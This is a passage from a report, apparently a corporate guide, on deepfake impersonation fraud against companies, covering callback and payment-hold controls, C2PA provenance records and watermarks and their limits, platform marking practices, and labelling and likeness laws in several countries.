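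Finally, a company can hold unusual payments for a day. The rule should cover single large transfers, first payments to a new account, and large totals over several days. At Arup, the employee made 15 transfers to five accounts, so a limit on each transfer might have missed some of them. Holding only payments to a list of risky countries isn't enough. According to Bot Mutiny, the New York group allegedly used accounts in the United States, Spain, Portugal and Austria as well as in China and the United Arab Emirates.

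A delay helps only if someone uses it to verify the request. The employee at Arup took about a week to discover the fraud, so an automatic 24-hour wait with no callback would probably only have postponed the loss by a day.

### The finance chief's case

Suppose an accounts clerk gets a WhatsApp message from the finance chief, followed by a link to a video call. The face and voice on the call are exactly like hers. She says the company is buying a competitor and will announce the deal on Friday, and that a lawyer needs €2.4 million in a holding account by tomorrow. She tells the clerk to keep this secret because the company is listed and a leak would be illegal.

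The clerk can stop the fraud as soon as the message arrives if the company has told staff that executives never request payments on WhatsApp. The company should also tell staff that the finance chief's approved avatar will never ask them for money, because they watch it every quarter and are used to seeing a synthetic version of her.

If the clerk takes the call anyway, the callback should expose the fraud. The clerk rings the number in the directory and reaches the real finance chief, who knows nothing about the earlier call.

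A fake finance chief demands secrecy to stop the employee from calling the real one to check. The demand sounds plausible because listed companies do restrict information before a deal. But calling the finance chief can't leak anything, since she is supposedly the one who told the employee about the deal. A company can state in its payment policy that no confidentiality agreement prevents an employee from calling back the person who gave the order. If the caller says she is about to board a plane and can't answer, the employee holds the payment until she lands.

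The fake lawyer is there to give a doubtful employee somebody to check with. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the supposed chief executive in the New York scheme told employees to contact the lawyers. An employee who rings a lawyer and hears the story confirmed may feel that he has verified it, although the fraudster supplied both the lawyer and the number. Looking up Daniel's name doesn't help, because the group often used real lawyers' names. The clerk would have to find the law firm's main number himself and ask for Daniel, or, better, skip the lawyer and ring the finance chief.

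If the clerk is convinced and enters the payment, the second approver can still stop it. She sees €2.4 million going to a new account with no contract, and the clerk says he can't discuss it. A good approver holds the payment, and the company has to back her even if the deal turns out to be real. She should also ask who first gave the instruction and how, then call that person herself.

A genuine executive can also be fooled into passing on a fraudulent request. At Fideuram, the order came from the real chairman, and only a call to the parent bank's chief executive or to the real lawyer would have exposed the fraud. Before making a large payment, a company therefore needs to call the person who supposedly made the original request, however senior the person who passed it on.

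The hold is the last barrier. While the payment waits until Wednesday, the treasury team sees it on a list of new payees and asks the finance chief about it. A similar check may have protected the New York investment firm whose operations department stopped a transfer at the last moment.

These steps don't take much time. If a company makes 40 large first payments a year and each callback takes five minutes, it spends three hours and 20 minutes a year on callbacks. Getting senior people to accept the steps is harder. Palmer (2026) points out in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* that employees find it difficult to refuse a boss. A finance chief who snaps at a clerk for calling back weakens the control for everyone, so it helps to thank the clerk instead.

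### Ordinary payment fraud with a new prop?

Arup's information chief describes the fraud against his company as "technology-enhanced social engineering". The fraudsters didn't break into any systems, and he considers impersonating someone for money a very old crime. Two other cases support his view. Criminals took millions from Maire Tecnimont without a known deepfake, and a handwritten script was one of the most effective parts of the alleged New York scheme.

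Palmer agrees that these frauds grew out of business email compromise, in which criminals request payments in forged or stolen emails, but he thinks deepfakes have "super-charged" them. He cites an estimate by Surfshark, a privacy software company, that deepfake fraud cost victims more than $1 billion in 2025, compared with $35 million in 2020. The estimate depends heavily on which frauds count as deepfakes, and reporters and police now look for them much more often than they did in 2020. Even without deepfakes, ordinary impostors would have taken some of the money.

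The New York case is weak evidence that AI increased the number of attempts. The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. Targeting 2,000 companies in that time would mean about 100 a month, which a few people could contact by email. The group may have used the synthetic voice only with employees who replied.

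There is a better case that a synthetic likeness makes an individual attempt more likely to succeed. At Arup, the employee was suspicious of the email until he saw familiar faces, and at Fideuram, a voice the chairman recognised supported the request. In both cases, the fake got past someone who was relying on recognising the other person, as people have long done on calls. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes. Researchers would need to compare similar attempts on similar employees, with and without a cloned voice, and the public cases don't allow that.

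A company deciding what to spend needs a callback whether or not deepfakes have made these frauds more successful, because it also needs to stop fraud by forged email. If deepfakes have made the frauds more successful, a callback is more valuable than before.

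## Can watermarks and provenance records show where a video came from?

A provenance record or a watermark can show that a video came from a particular AI tool if the tool marked the video and the mark survived. Neither can show that the person in the video agreed to it. A fraudster who makes a fake video of a finance chief with free software on their own computer can leave out the mark.

The marks are more useful for tracing a video once someone is suspicious. If a supplier receives a strange message from the finance chief and finds a Synthesia record in the file, she knows which platform to contact. Synthesia can then look up the account and the consent recording.

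### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Viewers see the records under the name Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) is a non-technical guide for companies and governments to what the records do and what to ask suppliers for.

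Suppose a platform generates the finance chief's quarterly update and adds a record. The process has five steps:

1. **Statements.** The platform lists facts about the video, such as which software made it and when. The standard calls these statements assertions.
2. **Hash.** The platform runs the file through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash. Changing a single frame produces a different code. The platform adds the hash to the statements, which ties them to this file.
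3. **Signature.** The platform bundles the statements into a claim and signs it with a secret key. Other people can check the signature with a matching public key, but they can't produce it.
4. **Certificate.** The platform attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms who holds the key.
5. **Validation.** The viewer's software calculates the hash again, checks the signature, and looks up whether it should trust the authority behind the certificate.

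C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the statements, claim and signature together a manifest. If somebody cuts a sentence from the update, the new hash won't match the old one. If somebody changes the statement "made with AI" to "filmed with a camera", the signature check fails. C2PA (2025) also maintains a list of trusted time-stamp services, so a viewer doesn't have to rely on the platform's clock to date the signature.

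C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how a provenance record can disclose the use of AI, mark the part of a picture that AI changed, and list the prompts and reference material. An avatar platform could therefore record which footage of the finance chief it used. That would help an investigator find the source, but it wouldn't show that she had supplied the footage.

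The hash also doesn't protect the whole video file, because the record is usually inside it and the formula has to skip some of the file. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, changes to the skipped part can go unnoticed, and validators should detect changes to every bit, including metadata outside the record. Some supporters have also overstated what the standard does, according to the critique, since C2PA didn't design it to determine whether something is authentic.

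### What happens when somebody changes the file

If a provenance record fails validation, a viewer can tell that the file or the record's statements changed after signing. A viewer can infer almost nothing from a missing record, so a forger will prefer to delete the record, which is also easier than altering it convincingly.

Honest users often delete provenance records by accident. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere could remove the metadata. A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it survives more of this handling.

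| What happens to the video | Provenance record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Still valid | Still detectable |
| Someone trims it in software that supports C2PA | The software can add a new record that refers to the old one | Usually survives |
| Someone trims it in other software | Disappears or fails the hash check | Usually survives |
| A website compresses it again | Often disappears | Often survives |
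| Someone records the screen | The new file has no record | May survive |
| Someone deliberately attacks the mark | Easy to remove | Harder to remove, but possible |

A platform can combine watermarks and provenance records by hiding an identification number in the picture and keeping a copy of the full record in a database. If a website strips the record from the file, a detector can read the number and retrieve the copy. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) consider this the most promising way to get reliable results.

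The NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, and several partner agencies describe an additional safeguard called fingerprinting. The platform calculates a code that stays roughly the same when the picture changes slightly, then stores it and searches for similar codes later. A fraudster can't strip the code out because it is never added to the file. But different videos can have similar codes, and Young and colleagues recommend the method for manual investigations rather than public labels.

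### Adding a person's or company's name

A normal C2PA signature identifies the product that made the file, such as Synthesia's video generator, but not the finance chief or her employer. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that the standard has focused on products since version 2.0 and points to a separate specification for identifying people and organisations.

That specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation add their own signature to a video. The finance chief's update could then have two signatures, one from the platform showing that its software generated the video and one from her employer showing that the company endorses it.

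The name in a signature is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. A large organisation can sign with an X.509 certificate, the type that secure websites use, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions*. The Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that anyone can create another kind of credential for themselves, so its software treats the issuers of such credentials as untrusted unless they are on an approved list. Without that list, the man who invented a finance director called Daniel Marsh could sign his videos in that name, and the signature would be mathematically valid.

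Unlike a consent recording, an identity assertion can cover a finished video, so the finance chief could watch the video and then sign it. Her signature would be good evidence that she approved the words in it, as long as she alone controls the key. Synthesia's guide to its provenance records doesn't describe a way for customers to add such a signature.

### How a detector finds an invisible watermark

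Google's SynthID is one of the best-documented watermarks in wide use. Google had applied it to more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). One neural network, the encoder, makes small changes to a finished picture. A second, the decoder, checks for those changes and produces a score.

Google trains SynthID on compressed, cropped, rotated and otherwise altered pictures so that its decoder learns to find the mark after such changes. The encoder adds the mark to the finished picture and doesn't depend on how the generator works, so an avatar platform could in principle use it without changing its own models. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images in May 2026 and for its audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

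A watermark can also carry a message, such as a number that identifies the platform or the video. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. A longer message is harder to read after compression, and viewers are more likely to notice a stronger signal.

#### An example with 48 bits

Suppose an avatar platform hides the same 48-bit pattern in every video. Its detector reads 48 bits from a file and counts how many match the pattern. In an unmarked video, each bit has a 50% chance of matching, so about 24 will match.

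The detector can't insist on all 48, because compression damages some of them. If it requires at least 41, the chance that an unmarked video passes is the chance of at least 41 heads in 48 flips:

P = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000031

C(48,41) is the number of ways to choose which 41 bits match. The result is about 3 in 10 million, so a social network that checked 100 million unmarked videos would wrongly flag about 31 of them.

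The platform could catch more damaged videos by requiring fewer matches, but this would also cause more false alarms. The table assumes that damage affects each bit independently.

| Matches required | Unmarked videos that pass | Marked videos found if 90% of bits are readable | Marked videos found if 80% of bits are readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 48 | 3 in 10 million | 90% | 23% |
| 36 of 48 | 1 in 2,800 | 99.9% | 85% |

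With the lower threshold, the same network would wrongly flag about 36,000 of its 100 million unmarked videos. That error rate might be acceptable for a forensic investigation of one suspicious file, but it is too high for labeling a network's videos automatically.

Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits in an unmarked picture usually don't behave like fair coin flips, so the formula can give a misleadingly low error rate. Google instead compares a new picture's score with the scores of a large set of pictures it knows to be unmarked. If the new picture scores higher than all 999 pictures in a set, Google can put the chance of an unmarked picture doing this at 1 in 1,000. To support a figure of 3 in 10 million, it would need more than three million unmarked pictures.

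Google can make the same comparison with pictures it knows are marked. The detector can then decline to answer when the evidence is unclear. That is sensible for a company investigating a suspicious video, because a wrong "unmarked" could mislead it as badly as a wrong "marked".

### Which avatar platforms mark their videos

Synthesia and Microsoft attach provenance records, while HeyGen has relied on a visible logo that paying customers can switch off.

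*Stay compliant with Content Credentials and AI labels* says Synthesia adds provenance records automatically on every plan. Viewers can open them from a menu in Synthesia's video player. In July 2026, Synthesia (2026) said it would add signed downloads, which carry the record with the file, later that year, and that it was still exploring invisible watermarks. Synthesia's help pages now describe the record as embedded in the file, but they don't mention the launch of signed downloads. A company that sends videos to suppliers should download one and test whether the file contains the record, because suppliers who receive the file can't use a record that appears only in the player.

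According to a July 2025 version of Microsoft's *Content credentials*, the Azure service puts a signed record in each avatar video. The record lists the "Microsoft Azure Text To Speech Avatar Service" as the generator.

HeyGen adds its logo to videos by default. It calls the logo a watermark, although it is an ordinary visible mark. Customers on paid plans can turn it off, and it then stays off for later videos. HeyGen suggests keeping the logo to show off that a video came from HeyGen, so it works partly as advertising. A viewer who has never heard of the company may not realise that the logo means the video was made with AI.

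In an explanation of how it complies with EU law, HeyGen cites disclosures on its website and in its terms, but no watermark or provenance record. HeyGen published both pages before new rules on marking took effect in August 2026, and it may have added marks since. Customers of HeyGen, D-ID or any other platform can check for marks by running a downloaded video through a public checker.

| Platform | Type of mark | Can a paying customer leave it out? |
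|---|---|---|
| Synthesia | Provenance record | No option described; the platform adds it automatically |
| Synthesia | Visible AI label | Yes, unless the company's workspace requires it |
| Microsoft | Provenance record | The service attaches one to every avatar video |
| HeyGen, before August 2026 | Visible logo | Yes |
| Vyond | Visible AI label | Yes; it is off by default |

Free Synthesia videos have visible marks by default, according to the company's AI governance practices. The difference between free and paid plans makes commercial sense, since few companies want another firm's logo on a results announcement, but a fraudster may be able to get a video with fewer visible marks by buying a subscription. Vyond's *Disclosing AI-Generated Content with a Label* describes a small "AI" label in the bottom-left corner, which the customer has to switch on.

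Synthesia's Acceptable Use Policy forbids customers from removing or disabling watermarks and other provenance signals. The policy gives Synthesia a reason to close an account, but it can't stop someone from recording the screen. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Synthesia has signed, calls for providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Using both is better than using either alone, because a screen recording that loses the metadata may still contain the watermark.

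### What happens on social networks

Provenance records are of little use to viewers if websites remove them from videos. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a provenance record, and posted it on eight social networks. All eight removed the record, according to the Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure.

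A network can read a video's provenance record, display a label and then discard the record, so a label doesn't mean that the record survived. The label informs ordinary viewers, but an investigator also wants the record, which might show the tool used and the date.

Indicator tested labels on a larger scale the same autumn. It published 516 posts with AI images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the networks correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

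| Network | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images, or 14% |

Every network except Instagram had improved at labelling AI content since the autumn, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the network. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC also reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. Meta had marked these images with a different kind of metadata.

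The networks can read the marks, but the tools and networks don't all use the same ones. This is encouraging for avatar platforms that have adopted C2PA, but the March audit and the Post's test used general-purpose AI tools, so they don't show how often LinkedIn would label a video from Synthesia or HeyGen.

Viewers can also check a file themselves if they know where to find a detector. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 AI providers, including HeyGen and Synthesia. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own tool, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*.

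A detector that recognises only one company's output is of limited use to a supplier who doesn't know which company's tool made a suspicious video. OpenAI's checker first covered OpenAI's own images and later added audio. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes a Content Credentials check in the Gemini apps that can read records from many companies' products. Google warns that users can't tell for certain from these records alone whether a file is AI-generated.

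### Removing and forging watermarks

Watermarks survive ordinary compression much more easily than deliberate attempts to remove them. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed invisible marks from images and sound almost perfectly, with little loss of quality. Other research found that AI image editing can destroy watermarks built to survive normal changes, because the editing software redraws the picture. Visible marks are even easier to remove. The Washington Post found that websites offering to erase Sora's logo appeared within weeks of the app's launch.

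Gowal and colleagues, who designed SynthID, accept that perfect security is impossible. They aim to make attacks difficult and expensive, particularly for anyone without access to the encoder or decoder. An attacker who can compare the same picture with and without the watermark has an advantage, because the difference reveals what the encoder did. An avatar platform that adds watermarks should therefore avoid giving customers both versions of a video.

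Public detectors create a similar problem. An attacker can alter a video slightly, submit it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues recommend extra protection, such as several watermarks or different keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. A platform could also limit how many files each person may check, but a strict limit would slow down journalists and fraud investigators, who also need the detector.

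#### Making a real video look fake

A forger can also add a mark where it doesn't belong. Suppose somebody films the finance chief admitting to colleagues that the company hid a loss. If her ally copies an AI watermark onto the genuine recording, the company can dismiss it as a deepfake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, a term that also covers making synthetic media appear authentic.

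A forger may not need to break the watermark. They could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to the background, and the tool might accurately record that AI had edited the video. A website that reduces this record to an "AI" label would mislead its viewers. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show where in the picture the edits are, which would let viewers see that the finance chief's face and words were untouched.

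Google ties each SynthID mark to the picture that contains it, so a mark copied to another picture is less likely to work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest comparing a marked picture with stored fingerprints of everything the generator has made. An avatar platform is well placed to do this because it generates every video on its own servers. If a file has the platform's watermark but matches no video the platform made, somebody may have forged the mark.

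If a signed provenance record identifies a video as a camera recording but the picture contains an AI watermark, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends investigating the conflict. Neither mark should automatically be trusted over the other. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as intelligence services, to defeat provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints.

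### Why a mark doesn't prove consent

Suppose an impostor passes a platform's consent check with a deepfake of the finance chief and makes a video. The platform attaches a record that correctly identifies its software as the source, with a matching hash and a genuine signature. A watermark would be just as accurate, but neither would show that the finance chief didn't know about the video.

A platform could add a signed statement that the depicted person had consented. Viewers would then know what the platform believed, and the signature would prevent others from changing the statement. But the statement would be wrong whenever the consent check was wrong. Listing the uses that the person had agreed to could also reveal private contract terms, so a reference number that the platform can look up in a dispute would be better.

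Young and colleagues point out that a valid record doesn't show that the content is true, and that how much to believe it depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. The platform will sign a video whether its profit figure is right or wrong.

### What a missing mark means

A video without a mark may be genuine footage, an approved avatar video that lost its provenance record when it was sent through WhatsApp, or a fake made with FaceFusion. When OpenAI's checker finds no mark, it rightly gives no definite answer about whether OpenAI's tools made the file.

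A missing mark is only weak evidence that a video is genuine. For example, staff might receive 1,000 videos of executives, of which 990 are genuine camera recordings without marks and 10 are fakes. Only two of the fakes come from tools that add a lasting mark. Before any check, the chance that a given video is fake is 1%. If a detector finds no mark, the chance falls only to 8 in 998, or 0.8%.

Finding a mark is much more informative. In this example, both marked videos are fakes. But in a company that regularly uses avatars, most marked videos may be approved, so the clerk still needs to know whether the finance chief approved this one.

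### Marks on a live call

Provenance records can now cover some live video. According to the video security company Irdeto, version 2.3 of the C2PA standard added live streaming, while earlier versions covered only finished files. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes one method, in which the start of the stream carries the full record and a set of temporary keys. Each later segment has a small signature that the viewer's software checks against those keys.

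This would suit a webcast of the finance chief's results, where thousands of people watch the same stream. It doesn't protect an ordinary Teams or Zoom call, because the new feature is for broadcast formats and meeting software normally sends video differently. If a fraudster plays a recording into a meeting, as the police believe happened at Arup, the meeting software captures the picture and compresses it again, so any record attached to the original file stays on the fraudster's computer.

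A watermark might survive transmission over a video call, but the meeting software could detect it only if the fraudster had used a tool that added one and the software checked for that company's mark during the call. A detector could catch a careless criminal who used a commercial voice cloning service with a lasting audio mark, but it would miss the output of a face-swapping program that adds no mark.

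Meeting software could instead sign the video of genuine participants. For internal calls, this would add little if everyone already has to log in with a company account.

### Signing genuine executive videos

A company can also use provenance records to vouch for its own videos. Vbrick runs a video platform for large companies, and its *Content Credentials* advertises signed records for chief executives' messages, leadership updates and sensitive internal video. Vbrick says its platform was the first of this kind that C2PA recognised as an official generator of Content Credentials.

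The *Content Credentials FAQ* on the Canadian website of the investment company Fidelity says the credentials "help prove that digital content is real and hasn't been changed". "Real" is an overstatement, because a camera can record a staged scene and a company can sign any file it chooses, including an avatar video.

For a video of an executive, whether the company authorised it is a more useful question than whether a camera filmed it. A finance chief's avatar update, for example, can be both synthetic and an official statement. A good provenance record can show both facts, with one signature from the avatar platform and another from the company.

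Signing can also make a missing mark more informative. If the company signs every executive video and publishes them all on one page, an unsigned video on that page should raise an alarm. But if somebody forwards a signed video through a messaging app that strips the record, the genuine video looks the same as an unsigned fake. The company should therefore send people a link to its page instead of the file.

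A supplier who opens a video on the company's website already has some assurance from the web address, and an employee who logs in to its intranet has more. The signature is most useful when a copy leaves the site, for example when a journalist receives the file and wants to know whether the company published it. A smaller company that shows its videos only on its intranet could reasonably spend its time on callbacks first.

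It also matters whether the company signs the video in the camera or after editing. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't produce a highly reliable record, because its owner may be able to tamper with the software or extract the key. They recommend keeping keys in a protected part of the hardware. Several new cameras and phones support C2PA, including Google's Pixel 10 and Nikon's Z6 III. But most viewers of a quarterly update don't need proof of what happened in front of the lens. If the company signs the video after editing, that is enough to show that it released this version.

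The company then has to protect its signing key. If the communications manager can sign without anyone else's approval, the manager can put a valid signature on a video in which the finance chief's avatar makes a false statement. The company could require the finance chief to confirm each signature on her registered phone after watching the finished video.

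## What does the law require of platforms and their customers?

Since August 2, 2026, European Union law has required a company that shows its staff a realistic avatar of the finance chief to tell them that AI made the video. The platform must separately put a machine-readable mark in the file. Other laws on data protection, contracts and likeness still require the finance chief's consent, but they don't specify how a platform should verify it.

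The United States has no equivalent federal labelling law. California regulates large AI providers, and New York regulates some advertisements. State laws differ on whether someone can sue over a copied face or voice.

### Who has to label a video in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it professionally. For the finance chief's update, Synthesia or HeyGen is the provider and her employer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that employees who follow their company's instructions don't count as deployers, so the communications manager who types the script has no separate duty.

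The platform, as provider, must make sure that software can recognise the output as AI-generated. The employer, as deployer, must disclose deepfakes in a way that people can notice without a special tool, so it can't rely on the platform's hidden mark. The provenance record in Synthesia's player doesn't replace a label either, because viewers have to open it from a menu, and the Commission doesn't accept information that people can easily miss.

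The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than most people would, to include realistic content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful even if nobody means to deceive. One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. The finance chief's quarterly update is almost identical, and her consent doesn't affect whether it needs a label. The definition also covers people who don't exist but plausibly could, so realistic stock avatars and invented likenesses will usually need a label too.

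Adding a small label to a video is much easier than arguing that staff who have watched the avatar every quarter no longer take it for real footage. The Commission's guidelines give that argument some support, since they tell deployers to consider the context and what the audience expects. But a new employee may not know about the avatar, and the guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

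The finance chief's approval of the script doesn't remove the need for a label. The Act has an exception for AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility, so the company could publish an AI-drafted results statement without a label. Deepfake video has no such exception, so the same words need a label when her avatar speaks them. The text rule also doesn't cover material on an internal network, because the company hasn't published it, but the deepfake rule applies whether or not a video is published.

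Another part of Article 50 covers real-time avatars. It requires the provider to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the finance chief's company connects Synthesia's avatar to its own language model and offers the result under its own name, the company may become a provider. The Commission treats an organisation as a provider if it builds a chatbot in-house for its own use.

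### Deadlines, fines and the code of practice

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave some companies more time to meet one of these duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers with systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to mark their output. The extension didn't cover the customers' duty to disclose deepfakes or the duty to tell people they are talking to AI. Synthesia opened its interactive avatars to large customers in July, so it had four extra months to start marking their output but no extra time to start telling people they were talking to AI.

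Companies don't have to label old deepfake videos. If the company made one update in July and another in September, only the September one needs a label, even if both are on the same intranet page. Viewers would find it odd to see a label on only one, though, and the Commission encourages companies to label older videos where this takes reasonable effort.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. Smaller companies face the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. Authorities must also consider how serious the violation was and whether it was deliberate.

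A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. It adds no duties beyond the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers that sign must mark files with both metadata and a watermark, and must offer a detector, normally free of charge. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) reports that these providers must also adopt a way to detect watermarks across different systems by February 2, 2027. This could help a supplier who receives a strange video and doesn't know which company's detector to try.

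The code recommends that customers put a label somewhere noticeable, such as the top corner of the picture, and repeat it during long or live videos for people who join late. The EU offers a free icon with the letters "AI", but companies can use an equivalent label.

A list from the European Commission (2026) shows that 266 organisations had signed the code by November 18. Synthesia and Microsoft signed the section for providers, while HeyGen and D-ID weren't on the list. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate and should expect more questions from the authorities. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the code's. A customer could reasonably ask HeyGen or D-ID for that comparison before signing a contract.

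### California and New York

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026. Lawmakers had postponed it from January 1 to match the EU's date, according to the National Law Review. It applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. The act may therefore not apply to a small avatar platform.

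A provider above the threshold must put a hidden disclosure in its images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool. It must also let users add a visible label that is very hard to remove. According to Terms.Law, the penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 30 days could cost $150,000.

Customers have disclosure responsibilities of their own under Article 50, as Synthesia tells them, but Synthesia overstates the case when it says the same of the Californian law. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires the provider to offer the visible label, and the user can decline it. The Act also binds businesses that license a provider's underlying system, but not a customer who only makes a video.

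California's rules may change soon. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative* reports that lawmakers were considering amendments to several requirements when the Act took effect. The Trump administration, which opposes most state regulation of AI, could also challenge the Act in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*.

New York's rule puts the duty on the advertiser instead. Since June 2026, section 396-b of the state's General Business Law has required anyone who produces or creates an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The rule exempts audio advertisements and AI used only to translate a human performer's words.

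This law defines a synthetic performer as a computer-made figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any identifiable one. An AI-generated stock avatar fits that definition, but an avatar of the finance chief probably doesn't, because it shows an identifiable person. So New Yorkers would learn that an invented presenter is synthetic, but not that the finance chief never spoke the words in her company's advertisement. The law makes more sense as protection for actors, who lose work to invented performers, than as protection for viewers.

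### China and India

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require both visible and hidden labels. A video needs a visible label on its opening frame and near the player, and its metadata must identify the content as synthetic. Someone who posts such a video online must declare it, and the website must check the metadata. A provider may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but the user then becomes responsible for labeling, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. Police investigating the impersonation of an executive could use that record to find the account behind an unlabeled video.

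India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. Services that let people make synthetic video must label it prominently and attach permanent metadata where technically feasible. They may not let users remove either. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. India's rule is stricter than California's, where the customer decides whether viewers see a label.

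### Who can sue over a copied likeness

Labelling laws mostly give powers to public authorities, so a person whose face or voice has been copied usually has to rely on a different law, which in the United States varies by state.

| Law | Who can sue | For what | Is a tool provider liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | The person depicted | Use in advertising or trade without written consent | Possibly, if it sells the likeness itself |
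| California Civil Code, section 3344 | The person depicted | Knowing use on products or in advertising without consent | The section doesn't mention tools |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, since July 2024 | The person depicted, and sometimes a record company | Unauthorised commercial use, or knowingly making an unauthorised likeness available to the public | Yes, if the tool's main purpose is to make unauthorised likenesses |
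| Illinois Right of Publicity Act, as amended in January 2025 | The person depicted, and sometimes a record company | Commercial use or public distribution of an unauthorised digital replica | Yes, if it facilitates a violation after learning of it |
| NO FAKES Act, a federal bill | The person depicted or whoever holds the rights | Unauthorised digital replicas | Yes, if the product is primarily designed to make them |
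| Denmark's bill, as drafted in 2025 | The person imitated | Sharing a realistic imitation with the public without consent | The draft targets sharing rather than tools |

The New York and California laws are much older than avatars. They apply well to advertisements but poorly to an internal results update, because nobody is selling anything in it. If a company keeps using its finance chief's avatar in staff training after she leaves, she may have a better claim under her contract or, in Europe, under data protection law than under these state laws.

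Part of the finance chief's contract could also be invalid. Since January 1, 2025, California and New York have refused to enforce a clause about digital replicas if all three of these conditions are met: it lets the replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. Her avatar replaces filming she would have done herself. If she signed a clause allowing "any business use" without a lawyer, the company might not be able to rely on it. Lawmakers were thinking mainly of performers, so a court would first have to decide whether the laws cover an executive's work.

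The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in both chambers of Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas. For a living adult, a licence could last at most ten years and would have to describe the intended uses. Online services would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a valid notice. In the summer of 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that neither chamber had considered any legislation on AI-generated images outside the context of sexual abuse. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

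Denmark's government proposed to protect everyone's appearance and voice through copyright law. As drafted, the bill would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of themselves, with exceptions for satire and parody, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. The draft concerns imitations shared with the public, so a video that stays on an intranet might not be covered. The government originally planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026. A company should check whether parliament has adopted the bill, and in what form, before relying on these details.

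According to DLA Piper, France's criminal code punishes the distribution of AI-generated content that shows an identifiable person without their consent, unless the content is obviously AI-generated or discloses that it is. A label can therefore prevent this offence even if the person never agreed, but the video could still violate their rights under privacy and data protection law.

### When the platform itself is liable

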